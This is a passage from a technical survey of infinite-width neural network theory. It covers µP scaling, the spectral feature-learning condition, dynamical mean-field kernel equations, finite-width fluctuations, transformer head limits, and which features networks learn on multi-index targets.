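Most large models are trained with the optimizer Adam or a close relative. Adam divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. Written without multipliers, µP sets each layer's initial variance and learning rate as follows, up to constants that do not depend on the width.

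| | Input weights | Hidden weights | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial variance | 1 | 1/n | 1/n² |
| SGD learning rate | n | 1 | 1/n |
| Adam learning rate | 1 | 1/n | 1/n |

Yang and Hu prove that, for SGD, µP is the only stable abc-parametrization in which the updates to every layer have an order-one effect and changes in the features also affect the output through the initial output weights. (Parametrizations that produce identical training count as one.) In any other feature-learning parametrization, a layer that receives smaller updates stays at its initial weights in the limit. For a two-layer network, µP is the same as the mean-field scaling.

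Suppose someone widens a network from 256 to 4,096 neurons per layer, a factor of 16. The settings change as follows:

| | Input weights | Hidden weights | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial standard deviation | unchanged | divided by 4 | divided by 16 |
| SGD learning rate | multiplied by 16 | unchanged | divided by 16 |
| Adam learning rate | unchanged | divided by 16 | divided by 16 |

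If a network of width 256 trains its hidden weights with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, one step moves each weight by about 0.001. When the incoming activations have size one and all the weight changes push in the same direction, a neuron's preactivation changes by 256 × 0.001 = 0.256. At width 4,096, the same rate would change it by 4.1, enough to disrupt the network. µP divides the rate by 16, to 0.0000625, which brings the change back to 0.256. Because each step then has the same effect at both widths, a learning rate tuned on the narrow network plausibly also suits the wide one once rescaled this way.

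The initial output shrinks as the width grows. If the output weights have a standard deviation of exactly 1/n, the output starts at about 0.06 in the narrow network and 0.016 in the wide one, whereas under SP it would start at about 1 in both.

### The same scaling from matrix norms

Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023) derived µP with elementary linear algebra in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*. They use the spectral norm of a matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector.

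A vector of n activations of order one has a length of about √n. A layer with n_in inputs and n_out outputs should therefore turn a vector of length √n_in into one of length √n_out. Training should change the result by a comparable amount. This suggests that both the weight matrix and each update to it should have a spectral norm of about

√(n_out/n_in).

A matrix can multiply a particular vector's length by less than its spectral norm, so the argument also requires that the matrices scale the relevant vectors by about their full spectral norms. For random Gaussian weights with standard deviation σ, the spectral norm is about σ(√n_in + √n_out), and a typical vector's length is multiplied by about σ√n_out. These are comparable if the layer has at least as many outputs as inputs, which is true of every layer except the output layer. An SGD update on one example is a multiple of g xᵀ, and it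 multiplies the length of x by exactly its spectral norm. Yang and colleagues start with one training step of a linear network, then extend the argument to several steps, nonlinear networks and several inputs.

The condition reproduces the whole µP table. For the initial weights:

- a hidden layer needs a norm of about one, so σ is about 1/√n;
- the input layer needs a norm of about √n, so σ is about one;
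- the output layer needs a norm of about 1/√n, so σ is about 1/n.

Squaring these gives the variances in the table.

For SGD, the norm of an update is the learning rate times the lengths of g and x. In the hidden layers, g has length about 1/√n and x has length about √n, so the norm is about equal to the learning rate, and both should be about one. In the input layer, g also has length about 1/√n but x has a fixed length, so the learning rate must be n to give a norm of √n. In the output layer, g has length of order one and x has length √n, so the learning rate must be 1/n to give a norm of 1/√n.

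Adam's first step essentially keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so on a single example the update has a spectral norm of η√(n_in n_out). Setting this equal to √(n_out/n_in) gives a learning rate of η = 1/n_in, where n_in is the number of inputs to the layer.

This derivation also shows that the movement of individual weights is a poor measure of feature learning in deep networks. At a width of 4,096, hidden weights start with a typical size of 1/64, and one µP update changes each by about 1/4,096. The update is 64 times smaller than the weights but affects the activations about as much, because it concentrates its effect on the direction of the current activations, while the initial random matrix spreads its effect over thousands of directions.

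### Computing an infinitely wide network that learns

Yang and Hu wanted to test the feature-learning limit itself on real data, instead of only training wide networks. To keep the computation manageable, they used two-layer networks without a nonlinearity, which can still learn features.

One test was Word2Vec, which learns word vectors by predicting words from their context. Good vectors can solve analogies: subtracting "woman" from "man" and adding "queen" should give a vector close to "king". The training texts were two Wikipedia extracts, text8, with a vocabulary of 71,291 words, and the larger fil9, with 142,276. The table gives the percentage of analogies solved.

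| | Width 256 | Width 1,024 | Infinite width, µP | Infinite width, NTK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text8 | 41.58 | 42.56 | 43.31 | 0.0 |
| fil9 | 54.24 | 55.69 | 56.45 | 0.0 |

The word vectors stay random in the NTK limit, so the network's answer is a random word from the vocabulary. The task is especially hard for a fixed kernel because the initial vectors contain no information about which words are related.

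The other test used Omniglot, which contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. The network received one example of each of five unfamiliar characters and then had to classify new drawings of them, so guessing would give 20%. Beforehand, it trained on many such tasks with MAML, which looks for weights that adapt to a new task in a few gradient steps. The kernel limits of the linear network reached 41.68%, while a finite network with only eight hidden neurons reached 64.54%. The accuracy of the finite networks rose with width toward that of the infinite-width µP network, which outperformed them all. The infinite-width µP network also outperformed the kernel limits of a ReLU network, so on this task learning features helped more than having a nonlinearity.

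In both tests, wide finite networks behave like the computed limit, and the limit retains the benefit of learned features. However, the restriction to linear networks matters, because Yang and Hu show that the infinitely wide linear network is exactly equivalent to a finite one with a particular non-random initialization, whose width is the number of inputs plus the number of outputs. For text8, that width is 142,582 neurons. For nonlinear networks, the limit's loss curves agreed with those of networks of width 1,024 and 4,096 over 100 random seeds, but this comparison used the activation φ(x) = x² on artificial data and covered only a few training steps.

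### Adam and other architectures

The original dichotomy covers SGD. Yang and Littwin (2023), in *Tensor Programs IVb*, proved that Adam does not prevent kernel behaviour either, even though it enlarges very small gradients. Adam processes each entry of a gradient matrix nonlinearly, so they added an operation to Tensor Programs that applies a nonlinear function to every entry of a matrix such as g xᵀ, and extended the master theorem to it.

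The same two regimes appear for all optimizers that update each weight as a function of its own past gradients. In the regime without feature learning, the output still evolves by a rule that does not involve the hidden activations, but unlike the NTK rule, it is not linear in the errors. Yang and Littwin also wrote down the µP limit for essentially any architecture, including the transformers used in current language models. As with SGD, the number of training steps stays fixed as the width grows.

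### Scaling with depth

None of these rules specifies what should happen when a network becomes deeper. Modern networks consist of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction to a running vector:

h_(k+1) = h_k + B^(-α) F_k(h_k),

where B is the number of blocks and F_k is a small network with its own weights. The common choices are α = 1/2, which divides each correction by √B, and α = 1, which divides it by B.

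The reasoning resembles that for the width of a two-layer network. Before training, the corrections are random and partly cancel, so together they have a size of B^(1/2-α). During training, all blocks change to reduce the same error, so their changes add up. If the sum is to have order one, the weights of each block must change its own output by about B^(α-1). For 64 blocks this gives:

| | α = 1/2 | α = 1 |
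|---|---|---|
| Combined correction before training | 1 | 1/8 |
| Change in each block's output due to its own weights | 1/8 | 1 |

With α = 1/2, the effect of a block's own weights vanishes as the network gets deeper, and the block responds almost linearly to changes in those weights. Its activations still change because the running vector it receives from earlier blocks changes. The block therefore meets the minimal criterion for feature learning but is lazy in its own weights. With α = 1, each block can make full use of its nonlinearity.

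Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Lazy*, found that the two choices lead transformers to different solutions. According to their theory, lazy layers learn only features close to their linearization, which wastes much of the benefit of depth. Their parametrization, CompleteP, combines µP with α = 1 so that no layer is lazy. Networks with and without lazy layers can both satisfy the minimal definition of feature learning, even though they learn different things.

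### Networks in standard parametrization learn features too

Practitioners have long trained large networks in SP, and these networks learn features. No single finite network contradicts the theorem, which concerns the limit. But the theory also predicts that, with SGD, the best learning rate should fall at least as fast as 1/n and feature learning should fade as networks get wider. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) observe that the best rates in practice fall much more slowly, often like 1/√n.

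Haas and colleagues tested two explanations and rejected both. The first was that updates and activations lose their alignment over a long training run, so that their effects no longer add up. They measured the alignment while training transformers for about 2,000 batches and found that it often decreased over time but hardly depended on the width. The second was that an early burst of instability moves the network to a region where large learning rates are safe. In a two-layer linear network, this effect did not raise the largest stable rate above order 1/n.

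Their explanation is the loss function. For the squared error, the training signal is f − y, the difference between output and target, so an output that grows with the width makes the next update larger. Classifiers and language models usually train with the cross-entropy loss instead. They convert their raw outputs, called logits, into probabilities, and the training signal is the difference between these probabilities and the correct answer. This difference cannot exceed one, however large the logits become.

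Haas and colleagues prove that this creates an additional regime for SGD. The learning rate is proportional to n^(-α), where α is now the exponent for width.

| | Logits | Change in later hidden layers | Change in first hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | bounded | vanishes | vanishes |
| α between 1/2 and 1 | grow like n^(1-α) | vanishes like n^(1/2-α) | vanishes |
| α = 1/2 | grow like √n | order one | vanishes like 1/n |
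| α below 1/2 | grow | grows without bound | training fails |

At α = 1/2, the network learns features in every hidden layer after the first, and training remains stable although the logits diverge. But with the squared error, training fails for any α below 1.

The experiments included perceptrons with up to 16,384 neurons per layer and language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. For deep perceptrons trained with SGD, the largest stable learning rate fell roughly as 1/n under the squared error and as 1/√n under cross-entropy, as predicted. In SP, cross-entropy also gave clearly better accuracy than the squared error, but the choice of loss mattered much less in µP.

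Yang and Littwin calculate that SP with Adam is in the feature-learning regime at a learning rate of 1/n, which they call the largest stable rate, and suggest that this may have contributed to Adam's success. Haas and colleagues find that at this rate the logits still diverge and the input layer hardly learns. The logits diverge because the changes in the last hidden layer line up with the initial output weights, so n contributions of size 1/√n add up to √n. In their language models, the best Adam learning rate fell roughly like 1/√n, but closer to 1/n when they removed the trainable parameters of the normalization layers, which rescale activations.

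The dichotomy theorem is therefore correct, but its definition of stability excludes the way many real networks train. Wide SP networks do learn features, though not equally in all layers, and the balance between layers shifts with the width. Widening an SP classifier from 256 to 4,096 neurons, with the learning rate scaled as 1/√n, makes its logits grow about four times as much and its first hidden layer change about one-sixteenth as much. Haas and colleagues still recommend µP's learning rates because of this shift.

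## What the limit equations fix and what they leave open

Training is guaranteed to change the activations of a wide µP network. Tensor Programs give exact formulas for this change, but the formulas soon become too large to evaluate. Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT), a method from statistical physics, describes the same infinite-width limit with equations that a computer can solve for small datasets. These equations show which properties of a wide trained network depend on its random initial weights and which do not.

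### One random neuron and the kernels around it

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, follow two kernels in each layer instead of the weights. The feature kernel of layer l compares the layer's activations on input x at time t with those on input x' at time t':

Φ_l(x, t; x', t') = (1/n) Σ φ(h_i(x, t)) φ(h_i(x', t')),

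where h_i is the preactivation of neuron i. The gradient kernel G_l makes the same comparison for g_i, the derivative of the output with respect to h_i, rescaled to be of order one. At any moment, the two kinds of kernel together give the NTK:

K(x, x') = Σ G_(l+1)(x, x') Φ_l(x, x').

The sum runs from l = 0, where Φ_0 compares the raw inputs, to the last hidden layer, where the gradient factor equals one.

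At infinite width, every neuron in a layer behaves like an independent draw from the same random process. Suppose the training examples are x_1 to x_P and the current errors are Δ_j = y_j − f(x_j). A neuron in layer l then has the preactivation

h(x, t) = u(x, t) + γ ∫ Σ_j [Δ_j(s) Φ_(l−1)(x, t; x_j, s) + A(x, t; x_j, s)] g(x_j, s) ds,

where the integral runs over the training time s from 0 to t.

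The first term, u, is the signal that reaches the neuron through its initial weights. It is Gaussian, and its covariance is the feature kernel of the layer below. The integral is the part added by training. Each example shifts the neuron's value in proportion to the example's error, its similarity to x in the layer below, and the neuron's influence on the output for that example. The term A corrects for signals travelling forwards and backwards through the same initial weights, which Tensor Programs also account for. A similar equation, using the gradient kernel of the layer above, describes g.

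The kernels therefore determine how a random neuron behaves. Averaging over random neurons in turn gives the kernels:

Φ_l(x, t; x', t') = ⟨φ(h(x, t)) φ(h(x', t'))⟩,

and likewise for G_l. A solution is a set of kernels that produces neurons whose averages are those same kernels, which is why physicists call such equations self-consistent.

The network divides its output by γn, where γ is the richness parameter, so γ is the inverse of the output multiplier that switched the student network between lazy and rich training. At γ = 0, the integral vanishes, the neurons keep their initial Gaussian distribution, and the equations reduce to the NTK limit. As γ grows, the neurons move further and their distribution becomes lopsided, with more extreme values. At γ = 1, the equations agree with the µP limit that Yang and Hu derived with Tensor Programs.

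### The training data are part of the equations

For a fully connected network, the training data enter these equations in only two places: the similarities between the raw inputs, in Φ_0, and the correct answers y_j. Bordelon and Pehlevan solve one case by hand that shows what the answers do. The network has two layers and no nonlinearity, and its training inputs are at right angles to one another, so that at the start the hidden layer represents all of them as equally dissimilar. If y is the list of correct answers and |y| its length, the hidden layer's kernel on the training set ends as the matrix

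I + (√(1 + γ²|y|²) − 1) y yᵀ/|y|²,

where I is the identity matrix, the kernel before training.

For two examples whose answers both have size |y| = 1, the cosine similarity between their hidden representations after training is as follows.

| | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 0 | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| Opposite answers | 0 | −0.17 | −0.82 |

Rich training makes the representations of examples with the same label more similar and those of examples with opposite labels less similar. The architecture and scaling alone don't determine these similarities, because flipping the sign of one example's label reverses its similarities to the others. For realistic data, no formula gives the similarities, and one has to solve the equations again for each dataset.

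### Solving the equations, and checking them

Bordelon and Pehlevan's numerical method starts from a guess for all the kernels, which determines the NTK and hence the errors during training. The method then samples many random neurons, computes each one's path, and averages over them to get new kernels. In the deep-network experiments, each round mixed 60% of the new kernels with 40% of the old ones. A network with three hidden layers needed about 15 rounds.

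The main test used ten images from CIFAR-10 and a network with three hidden layers of 2,500 neurons each. The equations correctly predicted the training loss, the distribution of preactivations before and after training, and the final kernels of every layer. To see how wide the network must be, Bordelon and Pehlevan trained narrower networks ten times each and computed the cosine similarity between predicted and measured kernels. The agreement was nearly perfect at widths of about 500 neurons per layer and above.

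The full equations matched the course of training in a linear network with five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, trained on 100 examples at γ = 1, but three simpler theories did not. One kept the NTK fixed, another included only the first correction for small γ, and the third ignored the link between forward and backward signals.

These tests are small because solving the equations takes so much memory and computing time. Each kernel has an entry for every pair of examples at every pair of times, so P examples and T time points require a PT × PT matrix. For ten images and 100 time points, that is a million numbers. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and 1,000 time points, it is 2.5 × 10^15 numbers, or about 10 petabytes for a single kernel. The computing time grows as P³T³. Solving the equations takes less computing time than training a network only if the network's width is much larger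 than PT.

Bordelon and Pehlevan acknowledge that their derivation is also not fully rigorous, because it relies on heuristic techniques from physics. Agreement with Tensor Programs supports the result at γ = 1, and the experiments support it at other values.

### What every initialization has in common

In this limit, neither the output nor the kernels depend on the random initial weights. Infinitely wide networks with the same architecture, data and training procedure therefore have the same kernels throughout training and give the same outputs, even on inputs unlike the training data.

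The order of the data can still matter. If training uses a fixed number of small batches, the kernels depend on which examples each batch contains. In Sirignano and Spiliopoulos's two-layer limit, the order averages out because the number of steps grows with the width. A seed usually sets both the initial weights and the data order, so two seeds can lead to different kernels even at infinite width.

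Researchers often look for an interpretable feature with a linear probe, a simple predictor trained on a layer's activations. If the probe is a ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, its predictions depend on the activations only through the kernel. Because the kernel is fixed in the infinite-width limit, if a probe can recognise French passages from one network's activations, a probe trained the same way on the same passages works equally well on the activations of a network with any other initialization.

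The equations also fix the distribution of neuron responses. For any finite list of inputs, the share of neurons in an infinitely wide network with a particular pattern of responses does not depend on the random initialization. If 2% of the neurons respond strongly to ten pictures of wheels and weakly to ten other pictures with one initialization, the same is true with any other. Only the positions of these neurons in the layer are random, and reordering neurons does not change what a network computes.

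The kernels and the distribution of responses are unlabeled, so they fall well short of a list of the network's interpretable features. To find out whether the network represents wheels, someone has to supply pictures of wheels, solve the equations with them included, and examine the result.

The limit equations also don't determine whether a particular real network contains a rare type of neuron. Suppose that in the limit, one neuron in 100,000 has a certain response. Among networks with 10,000 neurons in that layer, only about one in ten would contain such a neuron. The theory can still be accurate about the kernel, because a rare neuron hardly affects it.

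The result is stronger, in principle, for behaviour. In the experiment with altered handwritten digits, a network could use either ten informative pixels or the handwriting. In the limit, the balance between these two cues would be the same for every initialization, and so would the answers on the altered test images. But finding out which cue dominates requires solving the equations for those images, and if that takes more computation than training a wide network, it is better to train the network.

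### How far a finite network strays from the limit

Real networks have finite width, so their kernels do vary with the initial weights. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations in Mean Field*, calculate by how much. Let q stand for all the kernels and outputs over the course of training. Across random initializations, the probability density of q is proportional to

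exp(n S(q)),

where S does not depend on the width. Suppose S is lower by 0.01 at some q than at its peak. The density there is e^(−1), or 37%, of its peak value at a width of 100, but only e^(−100) of it at a width of 10,000. At infinite width, only the peak remains, and the peak is the solution of the DMFT equations.

Near its peak, the distribution is approximately Gaussian with a spread of order 1/√n, as for two-layer networks. The average over initializations differs from the infinite-width value by order 1/n. Ignoring task-dependent constants, a width of 256 gives random variation of about 6% and a shift in the average of about 0.4%.

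Bordelon and Pehlevan checked this with 1,000 two-layer networks of width 256, each trained on the same single example. The average kernel and the average prediction closely followed the infinite-width theory. The variation in training error across networks first grew, then disappeared as all the networks fitted the example, but their predictions on a new input still differed. Richer training reduced these differences, so rich networks were closer to their limit than lazy ones.

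The corrections grow with depth and the amount of data. In a four-layer linear network, the random variation of the feature kernels accumulated from one layer to the next. Each prediction has a variance of order 1/n, so with P training examples the variance of the total training error is of order P/n. The calculation includes only the leading corrections and breaks down when the number of examples is comparable to the width.

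A test on the full CIFAR-10 training set showed the effect of the shifted average. For each width, Bordelon and Pehlevan trained eight convolutional networks, a standard design for images, and averaged their outputs to remove most of the random variation. The narrower networks still learned more slowly. The gap between the training speed and its infinite-width value shrank in proportion to 1/n, as predicted, but below about 100 channels (the convolutional counterpart of neurons) this rule was no longer enough. With only 64 training images, the rule fitted well.

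### Fixed data and growing width

All these results take the width to infinity while the number of training steps, dataset size and depth stay fixed. The order of the limits matters because a kernel can be accurate for every pair of inputs while the full kernel matrix is inaccurate.

To see this, take a linear hidden layer and P inputs at right angles to one another. At infinite width, their kernel matrix is the identity before training, and all its eigenvalues equal one. At width n, each entry is off by only about 1/√n, but for large P and n the eigenvalues spread out between roughly

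(1 − √(P/n))² and (1 + √(P/n))².

At a width of 10,000, this range is 0.94 to 1.06 for ten inputs and 0 to 4 for 10,000 inputs, even though the individual entries are equally accurate in both cases. The eigenvalues set how quickly training fits different combinations of examples, so with 10,000 inputs the network would learn some combinations four times as fast as the limit predicts and others hardly at all.

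Large language models are closer to the second case. Simon and colleagues note that training that makes the best use of a computing budget increases the amount of data in proportion to the number of parameters. A network ten times wider at the same depth has about 100 times as many parameters, so it calls for about 100 times as much data. The ratio of data to width then grows tenfold, whereas the theory assumes it shrinks towards zero.

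The ratio P/n may overstate the problem for language models, which see most of their data only once. When Bordelon and Pehlevan gave a two-layer linear network fresh examples at every step, the variance depended on the ratio of input dimension to width instead of P/n. But using more data without repeating it requires more training steps or larger batches, and the theory holds both fixed.

Theorists can instead let data and width grow together at a fixed ratio. Simon and colleagues say such joint limits are common in studies of networks trained on random data. They think these limits are probably necessary to explain how the loss of large models falls with size, because an infinitely large network can fit a fixed dataset perfectly and so does not reproduce these scaling laws. In networks without residual connections, the ratio of width to depth plays a similar role. A joint limit can give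 a different result for each value of the ratio, so it does not define a single infinite-width network.

Many theorists nevertheless expect real networks to behave like noisy, finite approximations of some infinite one, much as a fine grid approximates smooth airflow in a computer simulation. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and say that nobody has yet made it precise or proved it. They add that a general benefit of finite size that no other method can provide would refute it.

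### Transformers have several widths

The width of a transformer, the architecture used in language models, can grow in more than one way. A transformer processes a sequence of words or image patches, and its attention layers let each position draw information from the others. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head computes a key vector and a query vector for every position. The dot product of a key and a query determines how strongly one position draws on another. The model's width is the number of heads, H, times the dimension of each head, d.

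Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan (2024), in *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics*, extend dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) to transformers. They find that the limit depends on whether the number of attention heads or the key/query dimension goes to infinity.

| | d grows, H fixed | H grows, d fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Output on a fixed input | same for every initialization | same for every initialization |
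| Attention in a single head | same for every initialization | random |
| Differences between heads | disappear | follow a fixed distribution |

The heads become identical in the first case because a stable limit requires dividing the dot product of keys and queries by d, as in µP. Standard transformers divide it by √d, but Bordelon and colleagues show that the gradients then diverge after two or more steps of SGD as d grows. Before training, keys and queries are independent and their dot product is of order √d, so dividing by d makes it close to zero when d is large. All heads in a layer therefore start with nearly the same attention and receive nearly the same updates, which makes them redundant.

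This collapse also occurred in trained networks. After 2,500 steps on CIFAR-5M, a much larger set of CIFAR-like images, the variance of attention across heads decreased with d, in proportion to 1/d², in transformers that divide attention scores by d, but not in those that divide by √d. Bordelon and colleagues consider the collapse potentially harmful, since some tasks may need several different attention patterns.

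Letting the number of heads grow preserves this diversity. Each head then behaves like an independent draw from a distribution that training changes, as neurons do in a fully connected layer. Real layers have far fewer heads than neurons, so chance matters more. If 1% of heads in the limit had a certain attention pattern, a layer with 128 heads would have only about a 72% chance of containing at least one. Studies that assign functions to individual heads could therefore get different results for different seeds, even if the models' outputs were almost the same.

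Bordelon and colleagues call the infinite-head limit "essentially uncomputable" and approximate it by averaging the outputs of their widest models. Early in training, the squared difference between the outputs of a model with H heads and this average fell in proportion to 1/H. Later in training, it fell more slowly as H increased.

The depth scaling also matters. Dividing each layer's contribution by the square root of the number of layers makes the layers lazy in their own weights. If d and the number of layers both go to infinity under this scaling, the attention scores remain zero throughout training, and every attention layer averages uniformly over positions.

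Bordelon and colleagues also trained small language models on web text for 10,000 steps, starting from a base model with four layers of eight heads. They used Adam, for which they have scaling arguments but no exact limit. Increasing d reduced the loss considerably more when attention scores were divided by √d than when they were divided by d, which is consistent with a benefit from diverse heads. The kernels of the running vector were nearly identical under both rules, differing slightly at large d, and were also very similar between models with many heads and models with large heads. Two transformers can therefore represent the same inputs as similar to each other while splitting the computation differently among their heads.

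## Solved cases: targets that depend on a few input directions

Solving the limit equations for a realistic dataset can take more computation than training the network. For some artificial tasks, though, theorists can work out on paper which features a network will learn, because they designed the tasks around those features.

The simplest of these tasks are single-index targets, y = g(v·x), where v is one direction in the d-dimensional input space. A multi-index target depends on k directions:

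y = g(u_1·x, ..., u_k·x),

where k stays fixed as d grows. The link function g combines the k components into an answer. A network has learned the features of such a target once the incoming weights of its neurons point mostly along the relevant directions.

The target may determine only the space that these directions span. For example, x_1² + x_2² depends only on the input's projection onto a plane, but rotating the two axes within that plane gives the same function, so no direction in the plane is special.

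### The cost of a fixed kernel

Describing k directions in a d-dimensional input space takes about kd numbers. Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and Erdogdu (2025), in *Learning Multi-Index Models with Neural Networks via Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, point out that an ideal learner therefore needs only about d examples if the input varies equally in all directions.

A fixed kernel needs many more examples. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) prove in *SGD learning on neural networks* that, for Gaussian inputs and for inputs of +1s and −1s, any method that fits coefficients to fixed features needs at least on the order of d^D examples to learn a polynomial of degree D. For D = 3 and d = 100, that is a million examples instead of a hundred. There are 161,700 ways to choose three coordinates out of 100, and a kernel that treats all coordinates alike cannot give extra weight to the right three.

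A network that learns features can do better, but how much better depends on the target.

### Two targets with the same three coordinates

Suppose every coordinate of x is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and compare the targets

x_1x_2x_3 and x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3.

Both depend on the same three coordinates and have degree three, so a fixed kernel needs on the order of d³ examples for either.

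Now take a neuron with output a φ(w·x) and a smooth activation function φ. Early in training the network's output is close to zero, so its error is simply y, and gradient descent changes the weight w_i at a rate proportional to the average of y φ'(w·x) x_i. The incoming weights start at about 1/√d, which is small, so one can expand φ' in powers of w·x and keep the largest term. Leaving out constants, the rates are:

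| | Target x_1x_2x_3 | Target x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in w_1 | w_2w_3 | 1 |
| Change in w_2 | w_1w_3 | w_1 |
| Change in w_3 | w_1w_2 | w_1w_2 |

For d = 100, all weights start at about 0.1. With the second target, w_1 grows immediately. Once w_1 is large, w_2 grows quickly too, and then w_3. With the first target, each of the three weights grows quickly only once the other two are large, and all three initially grow at a rate of only 0.01.

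Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) formalized this contrast in a theorem about two-layer networks in the mean-field limit, in *The merged-staircase property*. They write the target as a sum of products of coordinates. The target has the merged-staircase property if the products can be ordered so that each adds at most one new coordinate. The sum x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_1x_2x_3x_4 has this property, but x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 does not, because x_3x_4 adds two new coordinates in any ordering.

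The property is necessary for learning from a number of examples proportional to d, if training uses each example once. It is also sufficient, except for targets whose coefficients have special values, such as certain symmetric ones. Randomly chosen coefficients have such values with probability zero.

The proof of necessity relies on the initial weights, of size 1/√d, going to zero as d grows. If w_1, w_2 and w_3 all start at exactly zero, their rates of change for the target x_1x_2x_3 are also zero, so the solution of the limiting equation stays at its starting point. A real network starts with small but nonzero weights and eventually learns this target. The limit is accurate for training times proportional to d, and learning x_1x_2x_3 takes longer.

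### The leap, and how long training takes

In a 2023 paper, Abbe and colleagues introduced a number called the leap to cover the harder targets. The leap is the largest number of new coordinates that any single product adds when the products are ordered to make that number as small as possible. It is 1 for the staircase x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3, 2 for x_1 + x_1x_2x_3, and 3 for x_1x_2x_3 alone. For Gaussian inputs, Hermite polynomials replace the plain products and each new coordinate counts as many times as its degree, so the leap of a single-index target equals its information exponent.

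Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a network trained by SGD on the squared error, with a fresh example at every step, needs about

d^(max(leap − 1, 1))

steps, up to logarithmic factors. Each step updates d weights per neuron, which adds one to the exponent of the total computing time. For d = 100, the conjecture and the kernel bound give these rough numbers of examples:

| Target | Leap | Fixed kernel | SGD on a network |
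|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 | 1 | 10^6 | 100 |
| x_1x_2x_3 | 3 | 10^6 | 10^4 |
| x_1x_2x_3 + x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6 | 3 | 10^12 | 10^4 |
| x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6 | 6 | 10^12 | 10^10 |

The last two rows show that adding a simpler term to a target can reduce the training needed to learn it by a factor of a million. Abbe and colleagues compare this to a curriculum, in which easy lessons prepare students for hard ones.

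A short estimate explains the 10,000 steps for x_1x_2x_3. If the three weights are equal, each grows at the rate w², so starting from 0.1 they need about 10 units of time. With T steps of size η, this means ηT ≈ 10. But SGD uses only one example per step, and its gradient is mostly noise. Over T steps, the noise adds up to about η√T in each weight, which must stay below the initial 0.1 so that it doesn't overwhelm the signal. Together, these conditions give a step size of about 0.001 and about 10,000 steps.

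The leap also predicts the order in which the network learns directions. In one experiment, Abbe and colleagues trained a network of 300 neurons on inputs with 100 coordinates. The target was x_1 plus products of 5, 9 and 14 coordinates. The network learned x_1 after roughly d steps, the next four coordinates after about d³, another four after about d³, and the last five after about d⁴. The error stayed on a plateau before each new group was learned, then fell sharply. On each plateau the network is near a saddle point, where the gradient almost vanishes although the error is not minimal.

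The length of training therefore affects which features a network has learned. For the target x_1 + x_2x_3x_4 with d = 100, a network trained for 1,000 steps should respond to x_1 but hardly at all to x_2, x_3 and x_4, even though the target depends on all four.

The conjecture is much broader than the theorem Abbe and colleagues prove. The theorem covers two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs and targets built from nested products, where each product adds a leap of at least two. Training fits the incoming weights first and then the output weights, with an extra projection step to keep the incoming weights bounded. The relevant directions must be coordinate axes. The predicted time for each stage requires an adjusted step size and leaps that increase during training.

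A network can also find the right features without learning the function. On the staircase x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 with 50 Gaussian coordinates, a two-layer network of 1,000 neurons quickly aligned its weights with the right three coordinates but then struggled to fit the three terms. A five-layer network fitted them better and faster, and Abbe and colleagues leave the reason as an open question.

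### Reusing the data

The leap describes training that uses each example once and minimizes the squared error. Other kinds of training can detect directions that this kind misses.

When the inputs are Gaussian, the target y = x_1x_2x_3 is uncorrelated with any single coordinate or any product of two different coordinates, but y² is correlated with x_1², x_2² and x_3². Gradient descent can use this correlation if it trains on the same example twice. The first step changes the weights in proportion to y, and the second multiplies by y again, which produces a y² term. A different loss function can have a similar effect. With inputs of ±1, y² is always 1, so it contains no information about the coordinates.

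The generative exponent measures the difficulty that remains after the most helpful transformation of y. It is at most two for polynomials of Gaussian inputs, however large their leap. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, show that a two-layer network can take advantage of this to learn a broad class of polynomial targets in about d² time from about d examples, close to the theoretical minimum number. They describe the earlier sample counts based on the leap as sub-optimal.

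In their proof, training repeatedly multiplies each neuron's weight vector by the same matrix, a weighted average of xxᵀ over the training examples in which each example's weight depends on its answer. This amplifies the relevant directions and suppresses the noise from having few examples. Stopping first-layer training too early leaves too much noise, but continuing too long makes every neuron point in the strongest direction, and the network loses the others. Suppose two relevant directions start equally strong, and each multiplication scales one by 1 and the other by 0.8. The second is still 11% as strong as the first after 10 multiplications, but only about 0.001% as strong after 50.

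In this setting too, the features depend on when training stops, but here longer training can remove a feature. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by training the first layer for a carefully chosen time and only then fitting the output weights. Their theorem also requires that the weighted matrix reveal every relevant direction. With the squared error, the matrix does not do this for x_1x_2x_3, so that target would need a less common loss function.

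*Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) analyses standard gradient descent on a two-layer network with a fixed number of neurons. The network first learns the directions in which the gradient is large. Once the gradient has shrunk, training moves along directions in which the loss surface curves downwards. Whether such directions exist depends on a sharp threshold in the ratio of examples to input dimension. The analysis also offers an explanation of grokking, in which a network starts to do well on new inputs long after it has fitted its training data.

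### Few examples, but possibly enormous computation

If computing time does not matter, about d examples are enough for any leap and any generative exponent. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove this for two-layer networks trained with mean-field Langevin dynamics, which adds noise and weight decay to gradient descent. The number of examples they need grows almost linearly with an effective dimension,

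d_eff = (total variance of the input) / (average variance along the k relevant directions).

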